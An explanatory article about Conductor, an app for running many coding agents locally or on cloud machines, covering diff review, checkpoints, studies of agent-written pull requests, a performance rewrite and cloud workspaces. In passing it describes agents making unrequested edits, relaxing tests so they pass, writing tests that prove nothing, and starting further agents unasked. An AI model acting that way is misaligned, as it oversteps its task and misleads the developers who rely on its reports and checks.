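Suppose the agent working on the sales tax reports that it has finished. Conductor recommends trying the running app before reading any code, so the developer puts a lamp in the basket and sees the right total. They then open the diff viewer, which lists the changed files and shows the old and new lines. They can look at one commit at a time and undo the changes to any file.

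Conductor's *Diff viewer* lists missing tests and unrelated edits among the things to look for. Here, the developer asked only for rounding, but the agent also changed the tax rate in `settings.js`, which led to wrong prices in the search results. The developer comments on that line and asks for the old rate back. The comment becomes an attachment in the chat's message box, and the developer sends it to the agent, which can then identify the exact line.

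An agent can also do some of the reviewing. The Review button gives it the current diff and any review instructions the team has saved for the repository. Conductor's *Review and merge a workspace* recommends naming a priority, such as security or the safety of database changes. Claude has been able to attach its own comments to the code since January 2026, according to Conductor's *Changelog* (2026).

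The developer can also write to-do items, such as "ask the accountant about half cents". Conductor won't merge the workspace until someone has checked them off or removed them. Agents can use the same list to organise longer tasks, as Conductor's *Todos* explains. This only prevents merging inside Conductor, so a colleague could presumably still merge the branch on GitHub's website.

When the developer clicks Create PR, the agent drafts a description of the pull request from the diff. GitHub then runs the project's automatic checks, which usually include its tests. *The Checks tab* (Mogasemi, 2026) describes the screen that lists everything still blocking the merge, with a suggested action for each item: merge conflicts, failed checks, unanswered comments and open to-dos.

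When a check fails, the developer can send its log to the agent. The agent then commits a corrected version, and GitHub runs the checks again. The developer can send colleagues' GitHub comments to the agent in the same way. Conductor (2026) explains in its autumn release notes that a comment reappears as new if a colleague edits it after the developer has sent it. Sending logs and comments this way saves a lot of copying between windows, but the developer should still look at what the agent did, since a failing test can start to pass because the agent has fixed the code or because it has relaxed the test.

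Once the checks have passed and a colleague has approved the pull request, the developer merges it. Since late September 2026, Conductor has merged only the code in the workspace. If the pull request has since changed on GitHub, Conductor blocks the merge and links to GitHub. After merging, the developer archives the workspace, which removes it from the list of active work, and can restore it later with its chats.

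### Going back a turn

Comments work well when a change is nearly right. If the agent has taken the wrong approach altogether, returning to a checkpoint may be easier.

For example, the developer asks the gift-card agent to add expiry dates. The agent installs a package for handling dates, writes a migration (a file of instructions for changing the database's structure), runs it, and edits the checkout page. The developer then decides the cards should never expire. They point at their message and click the revert icon, and Conductor restores the files to how they were before the agent replied.

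It also permanently deletes that message and everything after it, so the agent no longer knows about the abandoned idea, as Conductor's *Checkpoints* explains. The developer also loses any useful discussion in those messages and any code edits made by hand since then.

Each checkpoint records the latest commit, the changes staged for the next one, and the contents of the files, including new files not yet added to Git. Conductor stores the checkpoint under a private name in the `.git` folder, outside the branch's history. Conductor's *How we built checkpointing* calls the equivalent features of Claude Code and Cursor "leaky". Anthropic's documentation supports this criticism of Claude Code, whose rewind feature tracks only edits made with Claude's file-editing tools. In the example, rewind could restore the checkout page but not the package list that the installer had rewritten.

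However, a Conductor checkpoint covers only files and Git's records. Reverting removes the migration file, but the database keeps its new expiry column, which the code no longer refers to. The developer has to remove the column by hand or rebuild the test database. Files that Git ignores, such as `.env`, probably also stay as the agent left them. If two agents have worked in the same workspace at the same time, reverting can't separate their changes.

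### Controls before the agent acts

Plan mode would have helped with the expiry dates, because the developer can send a plan back with comments before the agent edits anything. A line in the plan about adding a database column would have given the developer a chance to stop the agent in time. Conductor's *Agent modes* recommends plan mode for migrations, large reorganisations of code, and bugs whose cause is unknown. Conductor offers plan mode and checkpoints for Claude Code and Codex, but not for Cursor's agent or OpenCode.

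Dex Horthy, who runs the start-up HumanLayer, thinks planning matters more than later review. On a podcast from Qodo, a company that sells tools for enforcing coding standards on AI agents, he says a 200-line design document cuts rework on pull requests from 50% to under 5%. Planning plausibly helps, since correcting a sentence is easier than correcting forty files, but a guest's figure on a vendor's podcast is weak evidence for a tenfold improvement.

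Tool approval controls individual actions, such as running a command or fetching a web page. Conductor's *Tool Approval + Codex Plan Mode Beta* (2026) announced it on 19 March, eight months after the app launched, and only for companies that asked by email. Less than two weeks later, any user could turn it on for Claude Code, according to Conductor's *File Previews, Codex Personalities* (2026).

Tool approval works poorly with many agents. An agent does nothing while it waits for permission, and a developer with six agents could spend the day answering requests. After many harmless ones, they may well stop reading them. Plan mode needs the developer's attention once per task, when it is probably most useful.

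### Code as sawdust

In the interview with Mastra, Holtz describes code as "almost like the sawdust of the conversation," meaning that the valuable part is the chat in which people explained what they wanted. When a better model comes out two months later, a team could throw the code away, replay the conversation and get better code. He says he and his colleagues look at code less and less as the models improve. He still opens the diff viewer, but mainly to see which lines AI reviewers have commented on.

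There is a precedent for not reading generated code. Programmers rarely read the machine instructions that a compiler produces from their code, although an earlier generation sometimes had to. But unlike a compiler, which follows fixed rules, a model can produce different code each time it gets the same request.

That makes replaying a conversation risky for software that people already use. The shop's customers may hold gift cards numbered in a format that the first agent chose by itself. If nobody mentioned the format in the chat, the code is the only complete record of what the shop does, and a new model working from the chat could choose a different format, so the old cards would stop working.

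Holtz is more careful in practice than the sawdust remark suggests. He says in his conference talk that people wrongly assume his team rushes through pull requests of 30,000 lines. The team keeps what he calls "slop-free zones", parts of the code that need strict human review. One is the file of database migrations, where an automatic check requires a person to review any change. Strict review is sensible here because a bad migration can damage data that checkpoints can't restore.

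Conductor's users have also wanted to work more directly with the code than Holtz planned. The app still has the terminal he hadn't wanted, and he admits that the team "did finally acquiesce to user demand" and let people edit files. Conductor's *Manual Mode™* (2026) introduced the editor on 3 March for people who want to edit files directly "like a caveman". The team said it used the editor for small jobs, such as changing settings files, and otherwise asked the AI.

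Despite the joke, Conductor kept developing the feature. By April the editor could highlight syntax in more than 60 programming languages, up from about 25, and Conductor later tested editing directly in the diff. Eleven release titles between August 2025 and May 2026 mention diffs. This work suggests that Conductor's customers were still reading code.

### The case for reading

Nathan Sobo, the founder of the code editor Zed, takes the opposite view. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why IDEs Won't Die in the Age of AI Coding*, he believes developers will always need to look at source code, especially when they review AI-generated changes, and that a few lines in a terminal don't give them enough context. Both Sobo and Holtz have a commercial interest in their views, since Sobo sells a tool for reading code and Holtz sells one for delegating it.

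The most direct argument for reading the code is that tests cover only the cases somebody thought of. An agent that writes both the code and the test can put the same misunderstanding into both. If it believes that a gift card should reduce the price before tax, but the shop's rule is that the card pays part of the final bill, the test will confirm the wrong total. Tests can also miss the problem with the changed tax rate in `settings.js`. Every test on the tax branch can pass because the page that will break is still on another branch. A developer who knows about the search box can see the danger in one line of the diff.

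Security problems are even easier to miss. Tests usually check that authorized users can do something, and less often check that others are blocked. The gift-card page might show a stranger's balance to anyone who changes the card number in the web address, even if every test of an ordinary purchase passes. Someone who reads the code looking for permission checks could notice that this one is missing.

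Coding agents' terms of service consistently make the user legally responsible for the output, according to research cited in *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026). The paper also cites a finding that developers feel less ownership of code as agents become more autonomous. A developer who merges a payment page without reading its code is therefore responsible for code that may not feel like theirs, and may be unable to explain it to a customer who has lost money.

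The loss of understanding builds up over time. When a programmer leaves a human team, an experienced colleague can often take over the code. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues point out that no such colleague exists if an agent both writes a feature and repairs it. Horthy warns that unsupervised agents can quietly ruin a program's overall design until repairing it takes too much work. A reviewer who sees one diff at a time may miss this, because each change can look acceptable on its own.

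Holtz's side can reasonably reply that people are unreliable readers too, particularly of the tenth diff in an afternoon. A team can tell a reviewing agent to look for missing permission checks in every pull request, and it won't get tired. Both sides want the code checked, but they disagree about whether tests and reviewing agents catch what a human reader would.

### Studies of agent-written pull requests

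Many agent-written changes have reached the main code without any recorded human review. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite a study that puts the share at 61.4% of agent pull requests. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that the share of agent pull requests with no review fell from over 50% to about 12% by February 2026, slightly below the rate of about 14% for human pull requests. The newer figure is probably the better guide to current practice, but a recorded review can be a single click on "approve".

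The best evidence for reading less comes from a software company that told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of its developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored. Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests as before, automated review covered more of them than human review did, and people increasingly approved changes without commenting. Yet the share of changes that developers later reversed or fixed stayed flat.

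If human reading had been catching many serious defects, that share would probably have risen, so the result gives some support to Holtz's view. But reversals and fixes reflect only the problems that somebody noticed, and people who read less code may notice fewer. The figures also don't measure whether the engineers still understood their own software. And the company was an unusually favourable place for AI, with unlimited use of paid tools.

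In one study of open-source projects, agents' merged pull requests needed fixes more often than people's. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues compared 6,774 merged pull requests by five agents, from projects with at least 500 GitHub stars, with 5,044 by people. They searched for later fixes to the same files within 30 days. Two of the researchers judged a sample of 50 pairs by hand, and a Claude model judged the rest. In the period that both groups shared, 3.68% of the agents' merges needed a direct fix, against 2.34% of the human ones. Within the same projects, the odds of needing one were 1.62 times as high for agents (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39).

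So the agents' code was probably worse, but more than 95% of their merges had no confirmed fix within a month. The true defect rates must be higher for both groups, since the method misses later fixes and bugs that nobody found. The pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025, and today's models are much better. Only 63 of the pull requests followed for the full 30 days came from Claude Code, so the study provides little evidence about the agent that Conductor ran first.

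It found that, among merges in the same project that changed the same number of files, one with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds of needing a fix. So a workspace where the agent needed many rounds of correction probably deserves a careful reading even after all its checks pass.

*Who Finishes the Job?* covers only changes that someone merged. Reviewers reject agents' pull requests more often than people's, but a rejection doesn't always mean the code was bad. Research summarised in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) attributes most rejections to duplicate work, failed builds or tests, and reviewers who abandoned the pull request. In another study, which Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite, only 35.7% of rejections reflected a clear failure by the agent.

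Discussion also seems to work differently for agents' pull requests. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) covers 33,596 pull requests by agents and 6,618 by people. With more review activity, people's pull requests were more likely to be merged and agents' were less likely. Perhaps people used the comments to improve their code, while a long discussion of an agent's code was mostly a sign of trouble. If so, sending comments back to the agent may lead to fewer merged changes than Conductor's workflow implies. But this is only a correlation, and reviewers may have commented more on the agents' worst work.

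*Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of changes in which agents tried to make software faster, provides the most direct evidence in the dispute over tests. Of 30 such changes that maintainers had merged, nine brought no significant gain or made the software slower. Tests accompanied 28 of the 30 changes, but in 17 cases these tests also passed on the old code, so they couldn't show that the fix worked. Similarly, a price whose tax already comes to a whole number of cents can't show whether the shop's rounding works.

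This counts against relying on an agent's own tests, but human review did no better here, because maintainers had accepted all 30 changes. Reviewers might be better at spotting a missing permission check, since speed is hard to judge by reading code. A team could catch the empty tests automatically by running each new test on the old code, where it ought to fail. The study also found that nearly half of the merged fixes changed the software's behaviour on inputs their tests never reached, and this check wouldn't catch those changes. A person or a reviewing agent has to think of the missing inputs, and none of these studies compares how often each does so on the same code.

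## How the Mac app runs many agent processes at once

Each additional agent, whether it writes or reviews code, runs as another program on the developer's Mac. This was causing problems in early 2026. Conductor's release notes from late February and early March list memory leaks in Anthropic's software kit for running Claude, code that had slowed the app, and an error loop that could write huge log files. The company released a rebuilt app on 22 April, and de Campos explained the changes for performance.dev's *The Conductor Rewrite* (2026).

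### The parts of the app

Conductor's interface is a web page written with React, a library for building interfaces from components such as a sidebar or a chat. A framework called Tauri shows the page in a Mac window and connects it to the app's core, a program written in Rust. The core starts each agent as a child process, which is a separate running program, and supervises it. Conductor stores workspaces, chats, checkpoints and settings in SQLite, a database kept in a file on the Mac.

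When the shop's developer asks an agent to round the sales tax, the React page passes the message through Tauri to the Rust core. The core starts Claude Code if it isn't already running for that chat. Claude Code then goes through its usual loop, while the language model runs on Anthropic's servers. Conductor can stop the tax agent without disturbing the gift-card agent because they are separate processes.

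The separate processes also make macOS permission prompts a little clearer. Conductor says that since 18 September the prompts have identified the Claude Code, Codex or OpenCode process behind a request.

Because its database is local, the app can open an old chat without requesting it from a server. The performance.dev article concludes that the interface "never waits on the network", which is a little too strong. Pull-request information comes from GitHub, and before the April release the app showed a loading message at startup while it fetched that information. It now shows the last known status first. Some settings have also moved out of the database and into settings files, which Conductor introduced three days after the article appeared.

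### Why Tauri and not Electron

Electron is another framework for turning a web page into a desktop app. Every Electron app includes its own copy of Chromium, the browser engine behind Chrome, and Node, which runs JavaScript outside a browser. Tauri uses the operating system's web view, which on a Mac is Safari's engine, WebKit, so the app is smaller and starts faster. Tauri also suited Conductor because the code that supervises the agents was in Rust, the language Tauri apps use for work outside the web page.

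The developers of OpenCode moved their desktop app in the opposite direction, from Tauri to Electron. According to performance.dev, this wasn't because Tauri was slow. Brendonovich agrees in *Moving OpenCode Desktop to Electron* that neither framework is inherently faster, but the first problem the post describes is that WebKit rendered OpenCode's interface more slowly than Chromium did. The second is that OpenCode had to launch its server as a separate program, which delayed startup and sometimes failed. The server is written in TypeScript, a form of JavaScript, so it can run inside Electron's built-in Node.

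Brendonovich adds that Tauri apps perform best when their own logic is in Rust. Conductor is closer to that than OpenCode was, but this doesn't improve the performance of the agents it starts, which are other companies' programs.

OpenCode also wanted its app to look the same on every operating system. This matters less for an app that runs only on Macs, but WebKit also differs between versions of macOS. In May, Conductor added a warning that older versions of macOS might show diffs incorrectly (*Per-repo Spotlight, HTML previews*, 2026). The June release notes mention an "Alpha Chromium" version, so the team was apparently at least trying Chromium. The main app seems to have stayed with Tauri, since Desktop Insights, a service that scans published apps, still found Tauri, Rust and SQLite in the early October version.

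### Stopping idle agents

Ten open workspaces would normally mean ten running agent processes, even if the developer was using only three. Each process holds a session, uses memory and watches files for changes. The article doesn't give a memory figure, but if each process used 400 megabytes, ten would use 4 gigabytes, a quarter of the memory in a 16-gigabyte laptop.

Conductor stops a process that has been idle for some time. Claude Code saves each session to disk under a unique identifier, so the conversation is not lost. When the developer comes back, Conductor starts a new process with the option `--resume` and that identifier, and Claude Code loads the saved session. A developer could leave the gift-card workspace on Friday and type "make the card numbers twelve digits" on Monday, and the new process would still have Friday's discussion. If Conductor had stopped seven of the ten processes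 over the weekend, the other three would need 1.2 gigabytes.

This idea is older than the rewrite. Conductor began stopping idle Claude processes on 10 March, six weeks before the rebuilt app came out.

The article's claim that a stopped agent "loses nothing" is true of the saved conversation, but not always of background tasks, such as a long test run whose result the agent is waiting for. An agent waiting for a test run can look much like one with nothing left to do. Until a fix on 30 July, listed in Conductor's *Cloud Polish #2* (2026), Conductor could stop such tasks when a chat sat idle.

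Conductor has also had bugs when resuming sessions. In the two weeks after the rewrite, it fixed Codex sessions that lost the conversation history when the app restarted, Claude chats that failed because no conversation matched the session identifier, and long turns that got stuck after the agent process had stopped. It's unclear from the release notes how common these failures were or whether idle shutdown caused any of them. Losing the conversation history is probably the worst of the three, because a developer may not notice the loss until the agent writes code that contradicts an earlier decision.

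### The delay before the first reply

Before the rewrite, when the developer pressed Enter, the agent had to wait for Conductor to take a snapshot of the workspace, which lets the developer go back a turn. The snapshot script ran `git add -A`, which goes through the whole folder and records every new, changed or deleted file for a commit. This can take a noticeable time in a large project. Conductor uses a temporary list for these files, so the developer's own list of changes for the next commit stays the same.

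The rebuilt app takes this snapshot in the background and lets the agent start immediately. For example, if the snapshot takes two seconds and the model takes three to produce its first word, the developer now waits three seconds instead of five. These numbers are hypothetical, because neither the company nor the article published timings. The change would save almost no time on a small website, but in a large project it would save time on every message.

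Judging from how the snapshot works, there may be a problem that the article doesn't discuss. Suppose the agent edits `checkout.js` while Git is still going through the shop's files. The snapshot is correct if Git has already recorded that file. If it hasn't, the snapshot contains the agent's new version, and going back a turn would restore the other files but leave the edit to `checkout.js` in place. Conductor's list of what changed in that turn could also miss the edit, since Conductor compares snapshots to make the list.

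In most turns the snapshot probably finishes before the agent edits anything, because the agent has to wait for the model's reply and usually reads some files first. The risk should be highest in very large repositories, where the snapshot is slowest. Those repositories also gain the most from moving it to the background.

Two later fixes may be related. On 18 May the company fixed a bug that could make a turn's file changes appear empty even though the agent had modified files. An edit included in the starting snapshot would have this effect, but so would various other bugs. On 10 August the company fixed a bug that could make an agent's tool calls hang forever if a checkpoint stalled, which suggests that at least some tool calls were by then waiting for the snapshot.

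If the model can start working on its answer while Git records the files, and the agent has to wait only before it uses its tools, that's a sensible compromise. It would keep most of the time saved and protect the snapshot from the agent's own edits. It might not help if the developer, or a second agent in the same workspace, changed a file during those two seconds.

### Drawing less on the screen

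The team also had to find out why the window itself was slow, and here Tauri made the work harder. Safari's developer tools can show how long a function took, but not which React components redrew or why. React's own measuring tool can, but it doesn't run in Tauri's web view. The developers got around this by replacing the link to the Rust core with a stand-in and opening the same interface in Chrome. They then saw that fetching data wasn't the problem. React was redrawing far more than it needed to. (De Campos and his colleagues had barely known React when they started Conductor.)

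Conductor keeps the sidebar, chat, terminal and editor loaded at the same time. Whenever the user switched workspaces, React Router, the library that handled navigation, created new data objects for these panes. React checks whether it has received the same object, not whether its contents match, so all the panes redrew even though the values were often unchanged.

The team switched to TanStack Router, a library that keeps the old object unless a value in it has changed. For example, if the developer has filtered the workspace list to show only Claude's work, the unchanged filter no longer causes the app to redraw the list when they move to another workspace.

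In a long chat, Conductor draws only the messages on the screen and a few nearby, about 15 in all. An agent's reply arrives a few characters at a time, and Conductor redraws only that message as it arrives. A simple chat page might redraw every message in a 500-message conversation each time.

Virtualization means drawing only the visible part of a list. The article presents it as part of the rewrite, but Conductor's *Open dev scripts and more performant long chats* (2025) had already announced it that September. Since then, one virtualization bug slowed down switching between workspaces until March 2026, and another sometimes made the whole chat go blank until the company fixed it in May.

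### How much faster the app became

In its release note for the rewrite, Conductor (2026) says the app is "twice as fast" and 150 megabytes smaller, and uses less memory. It also says creating tabs, switching workspaces and rendering files are each 50% faster. These are the company's own measurements, and the company doesn't give the times before and after, the kind of Mac, or the size of the projects it tested. The performance.dev article explains the improvements but doesn't time them independently.

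"50% faster" is ambiguous. A workspace switch that used to take 300 milliseconds might now take 150 (half the time) or 200 (one and a half times the speed). The changes to React would make the app faster, and users would probably notice, but these figures don't show how long a switch takes with ten busy agents.

The saving of 150 megabytes came from replacing Node, which Conductor had been using to run the agent processes, with Bun, a lighter program that does the same job and starts faster. Conductor's *Big Terminal Mode* (2026) announced this change and the same 150 megabytes on 14 April, eight days before the rewrite, so the company seems to have announced one saving twice. Desktop Insights lists the October version at 114 megabytes. If the two figures measure the same thing, dropping Node removed more than half of the app.

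The company says it rebuilt the app "from scratch", but Conductor kept its basic design of a React page inside Tauri, with its data stored on the user's Mac.

### Memory leaks and slow chats after the rewrite

The rewrite didn't end the performance problems. These are some of the fixes from the following six months:

| Date in 2026 | Version | Problem fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | 0.65.0 | Excessive memory use while watching the Git state of workspaces |
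| 9 September | 0.85.0 | Freezes while replies arrived in long chats (reduced) |
| 29 September | 0.89.0 | High memory use that grew as the user opened more chats |
| 2 October | 0.89.5 | Long chats that sometimes took several seconds to open |
| 2 October | 0.90.0 | A memory leak that grew with every agent turn until the user restarted the app |
| 15 October | 0.91.0 | A crash loop when the user opened a chat with a very long history |

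The leak in version 0.90.0 is the most serious for an app meant to run many agents at once. A program with a memory leak keeps hold of memory it no longer needs. If the app leaks a little on every turn, a developer who keeps ten agents busy all day runs short of memory about ten times as fast as someone with one agent. Conductor (2026) doesn't say how much memory each turn leaked or when the leak began. Users couldn't easily have measured it, since the app's resource display overstated the memory used by Conductor's processes until mid-September.

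Virtualization lets the app draw, say, 15 messages instead of 500, but the app may still load all 500 from the database first. This is presumably why a long chat could take seconds to appear even though it scrolled smoothly once open. On 23 October the company also changed how messages load, so Conductor now loads the most recent ones first and fetches older ones when the user scrolls up.

Running many workspaces also requires many Git operations, because the app has to keep checking each workspace for changes. In late May the company reduced these background checks and changed the app so that Git operations in separate workspaces spend less time waiting for each other.

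Making the app faster does little to speed up the work the agents start. If ten agents run the shop's tests at once, they share the Mac's processor, and they can't continue while the Mac is asleep. In May, Conductor added a setting that keeps the Mac awake while an agent is working, but it turns off when the battery falls below 10%.

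## The case for moving agents to shared cloud computers

On 30 July 2026 the company introduced Conductor Cloud, a paid service in which agents run on rented machines and keep working after the user closes their laptop. Some users already had cloud workspaces. Conductor's *Settings & scrolls* (2026) lists improvements to them in May, and a week before the launch Conductor's *Early access multiplayer, API, background tasks, performance* (2026) offered a test version in which several people could work together. Holtz argues that a laptop is the wrong place for agents.

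### One machine per workspace

A virtual machine is a computer imitated by software on part of a larger computer. It has its own operating system and files, and programs inside it normally can't see what is outside. A microVM is a stripped-down version that starts quickly. According to its launch note (Conductor, 2026), Conductor rents microVMs from the hosting company Vercel and gives each cloud workspace its own, with the team's repositories and the software they depend on already installed.

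On the Mac, the online shop's three tasks (gift cards, the tax fix and the search box) have separate worktrees on one computer, while in the cloud each task has its own computer. All three agents can run the shop's test server on port 3000, so nobody has to change the code to use a reserved port. An agent that starts a test database inside its own machine can delete every order in it without breaking another agent's tests. However, if the shop's settings point to one shared database elsewhere, the agents can still interfere with each other there. Two branches that change the same line of the checkout page will still conflict when merged.

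Each machine has eight virtual processor cores and 16 gigabytes of memory, according to Conductor's *Cloud FAQ*. Ten workspaces therefore have 160 gigabytes between them, while ten agents on a laptop might have to share 16. Conductor (2026) announced in its August release notes that it had doubled the disk to 64 gigabytes, so the FAQ, which still lists 32, is probably out of date.

The cloud machines run Linux, which is fine for web development. A team making an iPhone app needs Apple's Xcode, which runs only on macOS, so its agents can't build the app in the cloud. Cloud agents can ask to run commands on the user's Mac, which may get around this limit, but the Mac has to be on.

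The team prepares all these machines through a template that Conductor calls a Cloud Computer. According to Conductor, it holds the repositories, software, environment variables and secrets (passwords and access keys) that every new workspace starts with. When someone changes the template and clicks "Build computer", later workspaces start from the new build, and existing ones keep their old environment. The team installs the shop's packages once, in the template, whereas on the Mac a typical setup script installs them again for every workspace.

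### Sleep, files and ports

A cloud machine sleeps after 20 minutes without agent or terminal activity, though keeping the workspace open in a focused Conductor window counts as activity. Sleep preserves files and chats but stops running programs, so a developer who comes back after lunch may have to restart the test server.

A second limit stops every machine, even a busy one, after 23 hours and 50 minutes, which can cut an agent off mid-turn. Conductor's *Work with cloud workspaces* tells users to reopen the workspace and resend the interrupted request. The limit presumably comes from Vercel, which limits a single run to 24 hours.

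The developer's tools are on the Mac and the code is now in the cloud, so Conductor has to connect the two. Port forwarding makes the shop's test server, running on port 3000 in the cloud, appear in the Mac's browser at an address such as `localhost:52143`. File sync copies the workspace one way, to a folder on the Mac, and the next sync may overwrite any changes the developer has made there. To edit the cloud files with a local editor, the developer has to connect through SSH, a standard way of working on a remote computer.

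### Why Holtz gave up on the laptop

Holtz and his colleagues began talking about the cloud in December 2025. He told Mastra that they hesitated for months because they didn't know how long models would be able to work alone. Anthropic's Fable models convinced him that agents would soon run for hours, days or even weeks, and people don't want to leave a MacBook open for a week.

Agents that can work for longer also need less attention. People used to switch constantly between chats, approving one agent's plan and prompting another to continue. If each agent can work for an hour without help, one person can run many more at once, and together the agents soon need more memory and processing power than a laptop has.

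His own team has already moved. "We don't use worktrees," he says, and he finds it odd that they once mattered so much to him. The team could use either version for free and chose the cloud, which is some evidence that it works well. But the team also built it, and presumably knows how to set up its own repository on it better than any customer would. The developers of the local version also no longer work in it every day, so they may notice its faults later than their users do.

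Engineers at Cursor came to a similar view. According to the description of their May conference session, Anthropic's *Giving coding agents their own computers* (2026), agents on a laptop compete for its resources, and people get stuck at one or two tasks at a time. Cursor gave each agent its own virtual machine, where it could also open a browser and test its changes. These agents produced more than 30% of the pull requests that Cursor merged internally. That's a lot of work, but Cursor sells cloud agents too, and most of its merged changes may still have come from elsewhere.

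The last step of Holtz's argument is weaker than the others. A long run needs a machine that stays on, and many agents need plenty of memory, but a desktop Mac can stay on, and an office server can do that and supply the memory too. Paseo, an open-source rival, runs its background program on any computer the user controls, and its desktop and phone apps connect to that computer. Conductor says it is building a version for customers' own cloud machines but doesn't offer one yet. Its present cloud also isn't well suited to runs of days or weeks because of the daily stop, which a desktop Mac doesn't have.

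### Several people in one chat

Holtz's other reason is that colleagues can share a cloud workspace. Suppose the developer wants a second opinion while the gift-card agent is still working. They send a colleague a link to the workspace, and the colleague opens the same chat, watches the agent's output arrive and types "the cards must work for refunds too". Without a shared workspace, the developer might open a pull request, post it in Slack and paste in parts of the conversation.

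The developer can also hand over the whole job. Conductor's *Multiplayer* describes a "Reassign to" command that makes a teammate responsible for the workspace. The new owner gets the conversation along with the code, and can look up why the card numbers have twelve digits, which a pull request often doesn't explain.

Even Holtz's team, the people keenest on sharing, have made fairly modest use of it so far. Holtz says they have mostly used it to get a quick review of a finished change. They are still working out the etiquette, such as whether to call a colleague into a chat or prepare some plans first and share those.

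Sharing also exposes people's unfinished work. Workspaces in a cloud organization are visible to the whole team by default, and Conductor added private ones on 9 September, six weeks after the launch. Since October, a teammate's profile has shown how much text their agents process each day. Some developers may not want a manager to see that figure or read their clumsy first attempts at a prompt.

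Holtz says that AI labs train models for conversations in which one person and the model take turns. If the developer writes "just so you know, the accountant wants half cents rounded up" to a colleague in a shared chat, the colleague understands that no reply is needed, but a model is likely to answer at length. Holtz blames this partly on the training and partly on the harness, the software around the model. Conductor can improve the harness, and since 23 October agents in shared chats have been able to tell who sent each message. Getting a model to stay silent when no reply is needed is harder, and probably requires the training Holtz is asking the labs for.

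### Programs, schedules and phones

The Conductor API lets other software create cloud workspaces, send prompts to agents and read their replies. Users have built Slack bots and phone apps with it. One user made a farm game in which each chicken represents a workspace. The chicken eats while its agent works and looks up when the agent is done.

Agents can also use the API. In the Mastra interview, Holtz opens a workspace that an agent had created on its own. In the shop, the tax agent might find the same rounding error on the refunds page and start another agent to fix it, which would keep the two fixes in separate diffs. But the second agent, which the developer never asked for, would use more of their AI subscription and produce another branch to review.

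Routines, introduced on 9 September, start an agent on a schedule or in response to a GitHub event, such as a new pull request with a certain label. Conductor's staff use them to write internal reports and prepare for daily meetings. The shop could have an agent read the error log at six every weekday morning. Scheduled work is one of the clearest reasons to use a cloud machine, because a laptop may well be asleep then.

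The iPhone app followed on 2 October and lets users chat with agents in cloud workspaces and merge pull requests. Holtz wanted a separate app because he finds Slack too noisy and because an app lets the company control things like notifications. He can imagine the phone becoming the main way people use Conductor, and agents later becoming its main users. People who want to read the diff before merging, rather than trust the automatic checks, will probably wait for a bigger screen.

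### Reasons to stay on the Mac

| | Local workspace | Cloud workspace |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Own folder and branch, but agents have the user's permissions on the Mac | Own virtual machine |
| Cost, besides the AI models | Free | $50 a month for Pro, $60 per user a month for Teams |
| Data exposure | Chats stay on the Mac and go to the model's provider | Conductor also stores the chats, and the code is on Vercel's machines |
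| Setup | Add the repository and, if needed, a setup script | Create an organization, connect GitHub, add an agent credential and build the template |

The prices come from Conductor's *Pricing*, and Paseo also lists the Pro plan at $50. In November, Conductor let existing Pro users keep the paid features for free as part of a plan, since cancelled, to close the cloud service. Up to five Pro users can work together. A group of five would pay $250 a month on Pro or $300 on Teams, which adds central billing and an administrator's page.

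Pro includes "a bunch of cloud workspace hours", which is too vague to be much use to a heavy user. Conductor doesn't yet charge separately for the machines' running time, but it plans to. On a Mac, the machine time for ten agents running all day costs only electricity, but nobody can work out what it will cost in the cloud until Conductor publishes a rate.

Privacy is a stronger reason for many companies to keep agents on the Mac. With a local workspace, messages go straight from the Mac to the model's provider, and Conductor says it never has access to them. Anthropic or OpenAI still receives the code that the agent reads. With a cloud workspace, Conductor and Vercel also hold some of the data. Conductor has passed a SOC 2 Type II audit, in which an outside auditor tests a company's security controls over a period of time. But its enterprise privacy setting blocks new cloud workspaces.

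The agents also need credentials, which must be copied off the Mac for them to work in the cloud. The template's secrets go into every new workspace, so a careless agent in any of them could expose the password to the shop's database. Using separate machines doesn't prevent this. A team can reduce the damage by putting only test passwords in the template.

Somebody also has to set up the second computer. Holtz admits that this "always sucks" and says that making it easy is now part of the company's job. At the end of Conductor's *Set up cloud*, an agent can do much of the work, including testing the repositories, editing the setup scripts and running builds. The effort makes more sense for a team of ten, who can all use the result, than for one person whose Mac already has everything the shop needs.

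Local workspaces also depend on fewer companies. They still need the internet to reach the model, but a Vercel outage doesn't stop them. They work with code hosted on GitLab or Bitbucket, while cloud workspaces accept only GitHub repositories.

### Bugs and security fixes in the cloud version

*How Conductor moved parallel coding agents from the laptop to the cloud*, a Vercel customer story by Dodds, quotes Holtz as saying that users "don't know the difference" between the local and cloud versions. Conductor's release notes make this hard to believe. Until late August, messages to a sleeping workspace could fail instead of waking it. In September the company fixed a bug that sometimes stopped file sync without warning, and in October it fixed one that made very long cloud chats take minutes to catch up. A new workspace's first message could also disappear if the user quit the app too early.

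Many of these bugs arise because the chat, the files and the agent are on different computers, and the software has to keep them in sync when a connection drops or a machine goes to sleep. Local workspaces mostly avoid this problem, but they had serious bugs of their own in the same months, including the memory leaks. Conductor doesn't say how many users any of these problems affected, so the notes show that the cloud version was immature but not which version failed more often.

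The security fixes are more informative. A virtual machine should contain a misbehaving agent much better than a folder does, and none of the fixes from August to early November describes an agent breaking out of one. Several concern the connections back to the Mac. On 9 September, Conductor fixed a bug that let cloud file sync write or delete files outside the workspace's folder. On 18 September, it stopped setup scripts in shared cloud workspaces from running automatically on collaborators' Macs, which might have let someone who could change a shared script run commands on a colleague's computer. In October, it strengthened file sync against malicious repositories.

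The local version had security flaws as well. Until the same September release, a specially written branch name could run commands on the Mac. Conductor doesn't report that anyone exploited any of these flaws. Cautious users of the cloud version may still want to leave file sync off unless a Mac tool needs the files. Since early September, they have been able to set new cloud workspaces to start with sync off.

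### Controlling a Mac from a phone

In October Conductor added remote control, an option between working at the Mac and moving agents to the cloud. The user turns it on, scans a QR code on the Mac with the iPhone app, and can then create local workspaces, send messages and stop agents from the phone. The code and the agents stay on the Mac, which Conductor keeps awake while the phone is connected if the Mac is plugged in.

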